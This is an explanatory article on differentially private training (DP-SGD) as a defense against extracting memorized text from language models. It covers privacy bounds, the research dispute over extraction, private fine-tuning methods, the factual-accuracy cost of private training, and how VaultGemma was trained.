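# Differentially private training of language models as a defense against extraction

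## DP-SGD and what its guarantee says about extraction

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Some of that text ends up stored in the weights, which is called memorization. Extraction means getting the model to output the stored text word for word or nearly so. A model can memorize a passage even if no prompt anyone has tried extracts it. Memorization and extraction matter because training data can include private emails, medical notes, passwords and copyrighted books.

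Differentially private training defends against extraction by changing the training procedure. It limits how far any single training example can move the weights, adds random noise to mask the movement that remains, and provides a mathematical guarantee. The usual algorithm is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It reduces model quality somewhat because the noise also interferes with what the model is supposed to learn.

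The threat of extraction is uneven across models and books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. However, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when given only the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D" and, along the way, the chapter headings. The output's similarity to the original was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Such cases are easy to miss in average rates. The same model had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the book collection in its training data, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*.

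### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) compares two training runs. Take a dataset D and a neighboring dataset D′ that differs from it by one record. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

An outcome here is a complete set of weights, and S can be any set of outcomes, such as all the models that would complete "my account number is" with a particular person's number. If training without that person's record produces such a model with some small probability p, training with the record produces one with probability at most e^ε p + δ. The same bound holds for any prompt, because the inequality covers every way of examining the weights.

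Epsilon sets the main limit through the factor e^ε, which is about 1.1 at epsilon 0.1, about 7.4 at epsilon 2 and nearly 3,000 at epsilon 8. Delta is a small allowance for exceeding that factor. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), which made DP-SGD practical for neural networks, recommends a delta smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability delta would satisfy the definition. With a million records and a delta of one in a million, that procedure would publish one record on average.

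The developer chooses the privacy unit, which is what counts as a record in the definition. It may be one sequence of 1,024 tokens, one document, or everything that one person contributed. Two models with the same epsilon can therefore offer very different protection. The copy of *The Great Gatsby* that Cooper and colleagues used has 270,870 characters, or about 66 sequences at roughly four characters per token. A guarantee for single sequences limits the influence of each sequence in the novel, but it gives much weaker protection to the whole novel, or to a person whose writing fills hundreds of sequences.

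Under group privacy, a procedure with a given epsilon for one unit has at most k times that epsilon for k units together, or for k copies of one text. The guarantee weakens quickly as k grows because epsilon is in an exponent. At epsilon 2, the factor e^(kε) is 7.4 for one copy, 55 for two and about 485 million for ten. Delta also grows, to δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Repetition is common in web text, and it also raises memorization in ordinary training. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), cites an experiment in which models trained on data with duplicates produced ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on deduplicated data. Removing duplicates before private training therefore reduces memorization that would otherwise take more noise to prevent, and more noise makes the model less accurate.

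### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent. For a small random batch of examples, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the prediction error would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

One might hope to train in this way and simply add noise to the finished weights. Abadi and colleagues rejected that approach. Nobody has a useful, tight bound on how much the final weights of a neural network depend on one example, so the noise would have to cover the worst case, and it would ruin the model. They put the protection inside every step instead:

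1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N training examples enters independently with the same probability q, so a batch holds qN examples on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient g to a maximum length C, by replacing it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction, while a shorter one stays as it is.
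4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add to every coordinate of the sum a random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and move the weights a short way against the result.

For a model with two weights, a batch of two examples might produce the gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). Suppose the clipping length is 1. The first gradient has length 5, so clipping divides it by 5, leaving (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays the same. The clipped gradients sum to (0.9, 1.2). With a noise multiplier of 1, DP-SGD then adds a random number with standard deviation 1 to each coordinate, and the sum might become (1.6, 0.5).

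Without the example whose gradient was (3, 4), the sum before noise would have been (0.3, 0.4), which is exactly 1 away from (0.9, 1.2). Clipping ensures that no example, however unusual its text, can shift the sum by more than that. Because this limit is fixed in advance, the program can set the noise to match. Someone who sees only (1.6, 0.5) has at best weak evidence of whether the example was included.

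In a batch that small, the noise drowns out the signal. In a batch of 1,000, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the same noise to a thousandth of the clipping length. This quantity, the noise-batch ratio, is why private training favors large batches. But larger batches also weaken the privacy guarantee, because each example takes part more often. Choosing the clipping length involves a similar tradeoff, since the noise grows with the length, but clipping too short may leave the gradients pointing far from the true direction. Abadi and colleagues suggest using the median length of the unclipped gradients.

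The last step is to add up the privacy loss over the whole run. For a given outcome, the privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between the outcome's probability with the record and without it. This loss varies with the noise, so it has a distribution. The simplest accounting uses a general theorem to combine worst-case figures for each step, which overstates the total. The "moments accountant" of Abadi and colleagues bounds the moments of the distribution at each step (averages that describe its spread and tails), adds their logarithms over all steps, and converts the total to an epsilon for a chosen delta. It also accounts for the random draw of each batch, which reduces the total because an example has no privacy loss in a step that doesn't use it.

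The moments accountant gives a much smaller epsilon than the best earlier theorem. With 1% of the data in each batch, a noise multiplier of 4 and a delta of 10^-5, a run of 10,000 steps has an epsilon of 1.26 by the moments accountant and 9.34 by the earlier theorem. Four times as many steps give 2.55 and 24.22. Under the newer accounting, epsilon grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, which makes long training runs practical. The proof assumes that each example enters a batch independently, but the experiments used shuffled data cut into batches, which was faster.

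The early results were on images. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 95% at epsilon 2 and 97% at epsilon 8, compared with 98.3% without differential privacy. On small color photographs, it was 67% at epsilon 2 and 73% at epsilon 8, compared with about 80% without differential privacy.

### From the guarantee to a chance of recovery

The definition limits a ratio. To turn it into a probability of extraction, one needs to know how well an attacker would do without the model. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, built their analysis on this comparison, for an attacker who knows the entire training set except for one record. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, made the bound tighter and extended it to attacks on many people's records at once. Let p0 be the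 chance that the attacker's guess would be right without access to the model. Then

chance of recovery ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p0) + δ.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies the attacker's odds by a ratio: the probability that training produces that model if the guessed secret is right, divided by the probability if it is wrong. When delta is zero, differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε for every model that training might produce, so the odds can grow by at most that factor. With a positive delta, the cap holds only on average over training runs.

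*VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee of epsilon 2 and delta 1.1 × 10^-10 for a language model of the same name, which Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. For a random nine-digit number that occurs in one record, p0 is one in a billion and the bound is about 7 in a billion, so even an attacker with full access to the weights is essentially guessing.

If an attacker could already guess a text half the time from context, the odds rise from 1 to at most 7.4, so the probability of guessing it is at most 88%. The same bound applies to membership inference (deciding whether a given text was in the training data), because it also starts from even odds.

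The bound weakens if the nine-digit number appears in more than one record. If it occurs in five records, group privacy raises epsilon to 10 and the bound to about 22 in a million. If it occurs in ten, epsilon is 20 and the bound is about one third. At twelve, the formula gives a number above 1, so it no longer limits the probability of extraction.

Swanberg and colleagues also calculated the epsilon needed to keep the attacker's advantage (the gain over prior guessing, as a share of the largest possible gain) below 5% for the most guessable secret of each kind. For random nine-digit numbers, an epsilon of 17.8 is enough. For names in the Enron emails, a public archive of one company's messages, epsilon must be 2.37 if the attacker knows the text around the name. For nine-digit passwords that people choose themselves, it must be 0.25, because so many people choose 123456789. A test that uses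 only random numbers can therefore overstate how well a given epsilon protects more guessable secrets.

The bound behind these figures assumes that neighboring datasets differ by the replacement of one record, while many guarantees, including that of Abadi and colleagues, are for adding or removing a record. It also assumes that records are independent. If other emails in the training data discuss the same secret, the guarantee for a single email does not cover what they reveal.

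### The dispute over extraction

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) argues that a small epsilon does not protect against extraction in general, though security researchers have often assumed it does. Differential privacy limits the gain over prior guessing, while extraction concerns the absolute chance that the model outputs the text. A famous copyrighted passage is easy to guess, so a model that prints it may have gained little from any one record, but the copyright owner has the same complaint however much the model gained.

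They formalize the argument by comparing two upper bounds. The first is the greatest advantage DP allows an attacker trying to distinguish neighboring datasets, which is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) when delta is zero. The second is the recovery bound, which is larger whenever p0 exceeds (e^ε − 1)/(3e^ε − 1). This threshold is 0.30 at epsilon 2 and never rises above one third, so for text with a prior chance above one third, resistance to distinguishing attacks does not carry over to extraction at any epsilon. The proof shows what the guarantee permits, but it does not exhibit a leaking model or show what training produces.

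In their experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older language model, on the Enron emails with DP at several values of epsilon. They then estimated how many queries an attacker would need to extract each fragment, assuming the attacker had all the preceding text and used the most favorable sampling settings. Private training lowered the share of extractable fragments, but lowering epsilon further had little effect. The share did not fall by several orders of magnitude, and the effect was weakest for fragments of ten tokens.

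This result is less damaging to DP than it may appear, because ten tokens of office email are often a stock phrase. Liu and colleagues found that, in GPT-2 models fine-tuned on the same archive, emails outside the training set were generally not much harder to extract than emails inside it. Where that is so, most of the measured extraction does not depend on any single record, and no value of epsilon would remove it. Cooper and colleagues saw the same effect in a model that had not trained on the full books in their test but still reproduced King James Bible passages quoted in one of them.

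Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, reply that DP does control extraction, provided the secret is hard enough to guess. Suppose a developer will accept an extraction risk of at most τ, where τ is no more than one half. With delta at zero, every private procedure keeps the risk within that limit if the attacker's prior chance of guessing the secret is at most τ/e^ε. For higher prior chances, they construct procedures that satisfy the definition of DP but whose extraction risk exceeds τ.

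They also express the threshold in bits of min-entropy, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the chance of the likeliest value. A secret is safe if its min-entropy is at least

ε × log2(e) + log2(m/τ),

where m is the number of candidates that the attacker may put forward. At epsilon 2, with one candidate and an accepted risk of 1%, this comes to about 9.5 bits, or a prior chance of 1 in 739. A random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits and clears it. A surname that the rest of the email half gives away does not. Copies multiply the epsilon term, so ten of them raise the requirement to 35.5 bits, more than the 29.9 bits of a random nine-digit number.

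Che and colleagues define privacy in terms of adding or removing a record, so their upper limits on extraction are somewhat higher than those of Swanberg and colleagues. At epsilon 2, the limit is 93% rather than 88% for the text that can be guessed half the time, and about one half rather than one third for ten copies of the nine-digit number.

Their test results are consistent with the threshold. In a simple mechanism that publishes noisy counts at epsilon 1, an attacker allowed four guesses recovered a secret of 2.5 bits 41% of the time and a secret of 10 bits 1% of the time. The published counts added little to the 41%, because guessing the four most likely values would have been right 35.5% of the time without them.

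The same authors used DP-SGD to fine-tune Pythia-410m, a small open model, on data with planted secrets, at epsilons from 0.05 to 16 and with up to eight copies of each secret. They extracted none. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how much training raised the model's confidence in the secret. Without privacy, this score rose from 0.007 with one copy to 0.552 with eight. The bound does not explain all of the protection, because at epsilon 16 with eight copies it permits complete recovery. In that range, the evidence for protection is one experiment, and a better attack might succeed.

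The two groups agree more than their titles suggest. Both accept that the guarantee is relative to how easily a text could be guessed beforehand, and that a private model can output a guessable text. Che and colleagues prove that, in their version of the attack, a procedure can be both private and extractable only on the guessable side of their threshold, and they place the counterexamples of Liu and colleagues there. The attacks differ in that Liu and colleagues count the queries needed to make the model emit a text in any context, whereas Che and colleagues allow unlimited queries after a fixed opening and restrict only the final list of candidates.

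Researchers still disagree about what a defense should prevent. If the harm is that a model reveals something nobody could otherwise have known, the threshold is the right test, and DP passes it for rare, high-entropy secrets. If the harm is the output itself, as in a copyright claim, the prior chance of producing the text is no excuse, and DP is the wrong defense for well-known texts. The threshold is also hard to apply outside artificial cases, because nobody knows the true p0 of a sentence of ordinary prose. Swanberg and colleagues had to estimate it for names, using the probability a public model assigned to each name in its context. For a novel widely quoted on the web, both p0 and the number of copies are high, so a guarantee for single sequences may not usefully limit how much of it a model reproduces.

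## Private fine-tuning of a publicly pretrained model

Developers commonly train a language model privately by starting with one pretrained on public text, usually a large scrape of the web, and then fine-tuning it on sensitive records, such as chat messages or medical notes. They use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, so the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning records.

### Why early attempts did badly

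Until about 2021, DP-SGD produced either poor language models or privacy guarantees too weak to mean much. One group had fine-tuned a model at an epsilon of at least 100. Researchers usually blamed the noise, and on their reasoning larger models should do worse. DP-SGD adds a random number to every coordinate of the gradient, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 125 million weights, so at a noise multiplier of 1 the noise is about 11,000 times the clipping length, while the clipped gradients of 1,000 examples add up to at most 1,000 times the clipping length.

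Memory was another obstacle. Ordinary training needs only one gradient for the whole batch, but clipping depends on the length of each example's gradient, and the simplest programs store each one in full. Private training needs batches of hundreds or thousands of examples, and in GPT-2 the gradients of just ten take up about 1.5 gigabytes for the embedding layer alone (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers).

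### The settings that restored accuracy

Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) showed in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* that most of the loss in accuracy was avoidable. They kept the basic algorithm, using a variant that feeds the noisy gradients to the Adam optimizer, and changed the training setup around it.

Pretraining made the largest difference. In one test, GPT-2 learned from about 40,000 examples to turn a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence. BLEU scores measured overlap with human-written answers from 0 to 100. With differential privacy at epsilon 3, the pretrained model scored 61.5 and the same network trained from random weights scored 15.5. Without differential privacy, they scored 69.5 and 65.7. Pretraining therefore raised the score by about 46 points in private training, compared with about 4 in ordinary training.

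The usual fine-tuning settings, small batches and a low learning rate (the size of each step), work poorly with DP-SGD. Large batches lower the noise-batch ratio, even with the higher noise multiplier needed to keep epsilon the same. They also mean fewer steps in each pass through the data, which a higher learning rate offsets. Li and colleagues got their best results by combining large batches with high learning rates. They also set the clipping length at 0.1, short enough to clip almost every gradient, whereas Abadi and colleagues had suggested the median gradient length.

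The last change made the new task resemble pretraining. Developers usually turn a language model into a classifier by adding an output layer with random weights, which they must train from scratch on the private data. Li and colleagues instead had the model fill in a blank. To classify a film review, it completed "It is ..." with a word such as "awesome" or "terrible". For RoBERTa-base, a model pretrained to fill in missing words, this raised accuracy on film reviews from 86.1% to 91.9% at epsilon 3.

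To solve the memory problem, they introduced ghost clipping, which finds the length of each example's gradient without ever storing the gradient. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. For each token position k in an example, training already computes the layer's input a_k and the gradient g_k of the error with respect to the layer's output. The example's gradient for W is the sum over all positions of the products g_k a_kᵀ, and each of these is as large as W itself. But its squared length is

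‖gradient‖² = Σ_j Σ_k (a_j · a_k)(g_j · g_k),

which needs only the dot products between pairs of positions. For an example with a single token, the length is simply the length of a times the length of g. For an example of 100 tokens, the program needs two tables of 10,000 numbers each, while the full gradient of GPT-2's embedding layer has about 38 million.

Adding up the squared lengths from all layers and taking the square root gives the length of the example's whole gradient, which determines the factor by which clipping must shrink it. The program multiplies each example's error by its factor, adds up the results, and runs the usual gradient computation on the total to get the sum of the clipped gradients. This requires one extra backward pass (the computation that produces gradients) per batch. Ghost clipping used about a third of the memory of Opacus, a standard library for private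 training, and nearly matched the memory use of ordinary training.

Dialogue generation was a harder test, because many different replies can be good. Li and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT-medium, a model pretrained on Reddit exchanges, on about 130,000 dialogue entries. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, rose from 14.3 without DP to 16.8 at epsilon 8 and 17.6 at epsilon 3. People rated the replies 3.26 out of 5 without DP, 3.09 at epsilon 8 and 2.82 at epsilon 3, but with only 100 ratings per model, the margins of error overlap.

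### Training a small added module

Working at the same time, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) accepted the noise argument in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* and trained fewer weights. Their most successful method was low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained matrix W, adds to it the product of two thin matrices, L and R, and trains only those two with DP-SGD. If W is 1,024 by 1,024 and L and R have a width of 16, DP-SGD trains 32,768 numbers instead of about a million. The product starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model. The noise can disturb W only in the few directions that L and R can express.

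Both groups tested RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million weights, on four standard tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and whether a film review is positive (SST-2). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
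| Without DP | 90.2 | 92.2 | 94.7 | 96.4 |
| LoRA, epsilon 6.7 (Yu and colleagues) | 87.8 | 87.4 | 90.8 | 95.3 |
| All weights, epsilon 8 (Li and colleagues) | 87.0 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 93.8 |
| All weights, epsilon 3 (Li and colleagues) | 86.4 | 86.4 | 90.8 | 93.0 |

DP lowers accuracy by between one and six percentage points. The relative increase in errors is larger. On QQP, LoRA's error rate rises from 7.8% without DP to 12.6% at epsilon 6.7.

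The results of Yu and colleagues at first seemed to confirm that training fewer weights was essential. Applying DP-SGD to all the weights of the smaller RoBERTa-base gave an average accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 87.2% for LoRA. But Li and colleagues had trained all the weights with about the same success as LoRA, so Yu and colleagues later attributed the gap to poor settings and low-precision arithmetic. Both groups also found that larger models did better under DP, contrary to the old reasoning. On MNLI, private training with LoRA lowered RoBERTa-base's accuracy by 4.1 points and RoBERTa-large's by only 2.4. Neither group could explain why the extra noise did so little harm.

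LoRA's clearer advantage is efficiency. For RoBERTa-large, it reduced memory use from 27.9 to 6.1 gigabytes and the time for one pass through the film reviews from 715 to 271 seconds. A developer can also store one copy of the pretrained model and a small module for each task.

### What current practice keeps

Public pretraining, large batches and LoRA are all still in use, but at least one library does without ghost clipping. In *JAX-Privacy*, McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) describe a library that Google has used to fine-tune models with several billion weights on thousands of machines. They left out ghost clipping because it needs special code for each type of layer, usually takes two backward passes, and is hard to check for errors. Their library instead computes the gradients of a few examples at a time in parallel, clips them, adds them to a running total and discards them. On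 a single consumer graphics card, private training of Transformers with up to about 100 million weights ran at 62% to 75% of the speed of ordinary training.

The library can also draw each batch at random, as the privacy proof assumes. McKenna and colleagues warn that the common shortcut of using shuffled, fixed batches invalidates the stated guarantee.

Finding the right learning rate still takes a lot of compute, because DP-SGD is sensitive to it and each trial on a large model is a full training run. Trials on the private data can also leak information, so Li and colleagues tuned their settings on the restaurant task and reused them elsewhere. In ordinary training, developers can tune a narrow model and use a formula to set the learning rate for a wide one. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that the usual formula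 fails under DP. In the paper's analysis, the noise in a layer grows with the square root of its width while the clipped gradient does not, so a layer four times as wide has twice as much noise relative to the gradient.

Their remedy is to add extra noise to the narrow model and adjust its clipping layer by layer until its noise-to-signal ratio matches the wide model's. Learning rates found this way matched or outperformed individually tuned ones on several kinds of network, including GPT-2. Model size therefore affects which settings work, though it doesn't prevent good results.

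### The unprotected pretraining data

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to calling the resulting models private. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' chat messages with an exceptionally strict guarantee, epsilon 0.1, and advertises the model as privacy-preserving. A man called Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The real GPT-2 has memorized this number, because he once included it in technical documents that went online. The leak doesn't violate the guarantee, because the number was never in the chat messages.

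Tramèr and colleagues argue that text anyone can read on the web may still be private. People post contact details for one purpose and don't expect a chatbot to repeat them for another. Others never chose to publish their words. For example, GPT-2's training data included a transcript of a long online conversation about politics whose participants probably didn't know anyone had recorded it. Tramèr and colleagues also worry that leaks from models labeled private will damage trust in differential privacy where it does cover all the data, as in a census.

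A company might reply that it promised to protect only its own records. Yu and colleagues come close to this position when they note that the pretrained models are already public, so any loss of privacy from them has already happened. The reply is sound for the company's own records, because fine-tuning with DP adds little to what an attacker could learn about any one chat message. Many organizations want only that protection. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (Catal, Rani and Gall, 2025) gives the example of companies that won't contribute their proprietary code because they fear a model will reproduce it. In the paper's tests on six code models, private fine-tuning with LoRA preserved the ability to write working code.

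But this reply doesn't help Peter W., and Tramèr and colleagues answer that a new product can do further harm by spreading old information to people who would never have found it. An accurate privacy label would specify which records are protected. To protect everyone in the training data, a developer has to either use DP from the start or pretrain on text that contains no sensitive material or comes with its owners' consent.

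Tramèr and colleagues doubt that the standard tests measure private learning. Li and colleagues and Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models pretrained on web text on more text of a similar kind, so the models had little to learn from the private data. Real private data, such as hospital records, may be less like the pretraining data. Evidence on how well the method works with such data is mixed. Tramèr and colleagues cite later work in which privately fine-tuned models read medical images almost as well as non-private models did, but that work had no comparison with private training from scratch, so it can't show how much the pretraining helped.

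### The cost in factual accuracy

*Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023), a review of the field, says private fine-tuning causes "only modest drops in utility". In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) looked for a drawback that the usual scores miss, using facts that the model couldn't have learned in pretraining. They used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-J 6B, an open model whose pretraining data ends in 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI, mostly about products and models that didn't exist in 2020, and 231 newer articles on science.

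They then gave the model an article's title and had it write the article. Another language model split the result into separate claims and checked each against the real article. For the AI articles, fine-tuning without DP raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With DP, most of that gain disappeared at epsilon 16 (33.8%) and all of it at epsilon 8 (31.6%).

The score at epsilon 8 is below the starting point, but that may be chance. The drop may also come from something other than the noise DP adds, because a control model trained without DP on older articles only scored 30.3%. The difference between epsilon 16 and ordinary fine-tuning is statistically significant when each generated article counts separately, but not when the test compares the worst article on each topic. On science, where the model had more relevant background, the share was 52.1% before fine-tuning, 56.1%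 after fine-tuning without DP, and about 53.5% at both epsilons.

The gap was larger when graduate students in computer science rated claims from a sample of the AI articles. Where both models had done relatively well on the automatic score, the students found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the claims from the model at epsilon 16. Their judgments often disagreed with the automatic checker, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the ordinary model did better by both methods.

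This did not show up in perplexity. On the science topics, the private model's text often had lower perplexity than the ordinary model's, yet fewer of its claims were true to the source. The errors were also fluent and consistent. When asked about AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI system that designs algorithms, the ordinary model wrongly described it as a tool for generating molecular structures, while both private models described it as a video game and gave details of its enemies and development studio.

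Ramesh and colleagues link these errors to flatter output distributions. In the privately trained models, the top 90% of the probability was spread over more candidates for the next token, and the number of candidates grew as epsilon decreased. They use a toy model to show how this could produce false statements. The model learned made-up facts by counting which word followed which, and adding noise to the counts gave some probability to pairs of words that had never occurred together. It produced more false statements as they added more noise.

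A flatter distribution alone doesn't explain the result. The private models also had flatter distributions on older Wikipedia articles from GPT-J's pretraining data, but their factual scores there were about the same as the ordinary model's. The private and ordinary models ranked the most likely tokens more similarly on those articles than on the new ones, where wrong tokens could rank above right ones. Private fine-tuning seems to preserve old knowledge but fail to add new knowledge, so the model makes up details instead.

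A privately fine-tuned model is much more likely to learn a fact that recurs often. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an epsilon of about 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all, for the model to learn it. At an epsilon of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even at 60 appearances per pass. These thresholds probably overstate the problem for larger projects, because the batches held only 64 examples, compared with 4,096 in the GPT-J experiment.

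Some loss of this kind follows from the guarantee itself, because DP-SGD does not distinguish a useful fact that occurs in one record from a secret that occurs in one record. Clipping and noise suppress both. Under group privacy, the guarantee weakens as more records contain the same information, so repetition makes a fact easier to learn and a secret harder to protect. A strict guarantee therefore limits what a hospital's model can learn about a rare disease from three patients' notes.

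The same tests on VaultGemma, which Google trained with DP from the start at epsilon 2, show a wider gap. The table gives the percentage of supported claims for VaultGemma and three models trained without DP.

| Articles | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | VaultGemma 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 51.9 | 49.4 | 43.2 | 27.7 |
| Science | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Older Wikipedia | 26.6 | 28.7 | 22.0 | 17.6 |

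The most striking result is that VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL on science, even though it had probably trained on the articles. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, before the articles existed, and its training data excluded Wikipedia. VaultGemma easily beat GPT-2 XL on AI, where most of the subjects were absent from GPT-2 XL's training data.

Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and the other Gemma models, because none of them matches it in both size and training data. Gemma 3 1B is about the same size but was trained on a different data mixture, and Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture but is twice as large. Isolating the effect of DP would require training a second model of VaultGemma's size on the same data without DP.

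## VaultGemma: a model trained privately from scratch

Google trained VaultGemma with DP-SGD starting from random weights, so its privacy guarantee covers the pretraining data, which private fine-tuning does not protect. Private pretraining is harder than private fine-tuning because the model has to learn everything, including grammar and facts, from noisy gradients. Finding good settings by trial and error would also take too much compute for a model with a billion weights.

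### Predicting the loss of a private model

Developers usually plan a large training run with a scaling law, which is fitted to many small runs and predicts the loss (average prediction error) of a larger one. Without DP, a common rule from these laws is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a replacement for this rule in private training.

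The loss of a private run depends on the model's size, the number of steps, the batch size, the amount of data and epsilon, which makes too many combinations to test. McKenna and colleagues simplified the problem by using the noise-batch ratio. Because the noise added for privacy usually far outweighs the natural variation between batches, they assumed that runs with the same model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio would reach about the same loss, regardless of the batch size, dataset and epsilon that produced that ratio. They could then train every model with a batch size of only 1,024 and set the noise directly.

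They trained BERT models of 4.5 million to 778 million weights, which learn to fill in missing words. They used 18 noise-batch ratios, from about 0.016 to about 1.2 × 10^-7, and also trained without noise. Runs lasted up to 128,000 steps. They then smoothed the measured losses, extended the curves to longer runs and interpolated between the settings they tested.

A developer planning a new run starts with a fixed amount of data, an epsilon and a compute budget. Training takes roughly 6 arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the developer can list the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that use up the budget. For each combination, privacy accounting software computes the lowest noise-batch ratio that satisfies epsilon, and the fitted curves give the expected loss.

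The best private model was usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private model for the same compute. With 10^22 operations, the non-private rule gives about 10 billion weights, while the best private model had about 100 million. The compute saved by using a smaller model is used to process more tokens, mostly through larger batches. At epsilons from 1 to 10, the best ratio was typically 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per weight. Even at epsilon 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratios were closer to those at epsilon 1 than to the non-private rule.

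Good settings cut the compute needed by a factor of 5 to 100. In one comparison on 10 million sequences, they needed 2 × 10^18 operations to match the best of three plausible fixed setups that each used 10^19. The reduction was more than 100-fold compared with the setup closest to the non-private rule.

Extra compute eventually stops helping. The table shows roughly where this happened for several combinations of data and epsilon, with the best model size and the loss at that point.

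| Sequences | Epsilon | Useful compute (operations) | Best size (weights) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10^19 | 17 million | 3.73 |
| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10^20 | 49 million | 2.81 |
| 10 million | 64 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 330 million | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 130 million | 2.26 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 330 million | 1.66 |

A developer who has 10 million sequences and trains at epsilon 4 can reach a loss of 1.66 either by raising epsilon to 64, which gives up nearly all of the formal guarantee, or by collecting ten times as much data. More data helps because each sequence enters a smaller share of the batches, so the same epsilon requires less noise. Private pretraining therefore suits organizations with very large datasets.

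These figures are for one kind of model and one dataset, and the central assumption isn't exact. When McKenna and colleagues varied the real batch size while keeping the noise-batch ratio fixed, their smallest model did better with smaller batches at medium and high noise, which they couldn't fully explain.

### How Google trained VaultGemma

VaultGemma predicts the next token, a different task from BERT's. Its developers fitted a new scaling law with a similar method, this time training each configuration at seven learning rates to estimate the best rate. *VaultGemma* reports that the finished model's loss was within 1% of the prediction. This is good evidence for the method, but it comes from a single large run.

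The model has about 1 billion weights. Google trained it on the same data mixture as Gemma 2, about 13 trillion tokens of mainly English web pages, code and scientific articles. Google cut this text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, because short sequences take less compute, which leaves more for large batches. Training ran for 100,000 steps with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The guarantee for a single sequence is an epsilon of at most 2 and a delta of at most 1.1 × 10^-10. That delta is roughly one divided by the number of sequences, which is about the largest value usually advised.

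The size of the batch explains how the model could learn at all. Taking the clipping length as 1, the noise-batch ratio is

0.614 / 517,989 ≈ 1.2 × 10^-6.

This is the noise on each coordinate. With a billion coordinates, the whole noise vector is about √(10^9) times as long:

31,600 × 1.2 × 10^-6 ≈ 0.04.

The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1. In practice it is shorter, because gradients from different sequences point in different directions, but it can still stand out against noise of length 0.04.

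With a batch of 1,000 and the same noise multiplier, the noise-batch ratio would be about 6 × 10^-4 and the noise vector would have a length of about 19, many times longer than the largest possible signal. Smaller batches allow a somewhat lower noise multiplier at the same epsilon, but bringing the noise vector's length back down to 0.04 would require a multiplier of about 0.0012, which is too low to hide any sequence in the batch.

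Google used 2,048 TPU chips. Each chip processed four sequences at a time, and the program added up the results of 64 such rounds before each step, so a step had room for 524,288 sequences. Because sequences enter each batch independently at random, the number drawn varies from step to step. The program filled empty places with padding and would have dropped any sequences that didn't fit. This would almost never have happened, because there were about 6,300 places to spare on average and the number drawn has a standard deviation of about 720.

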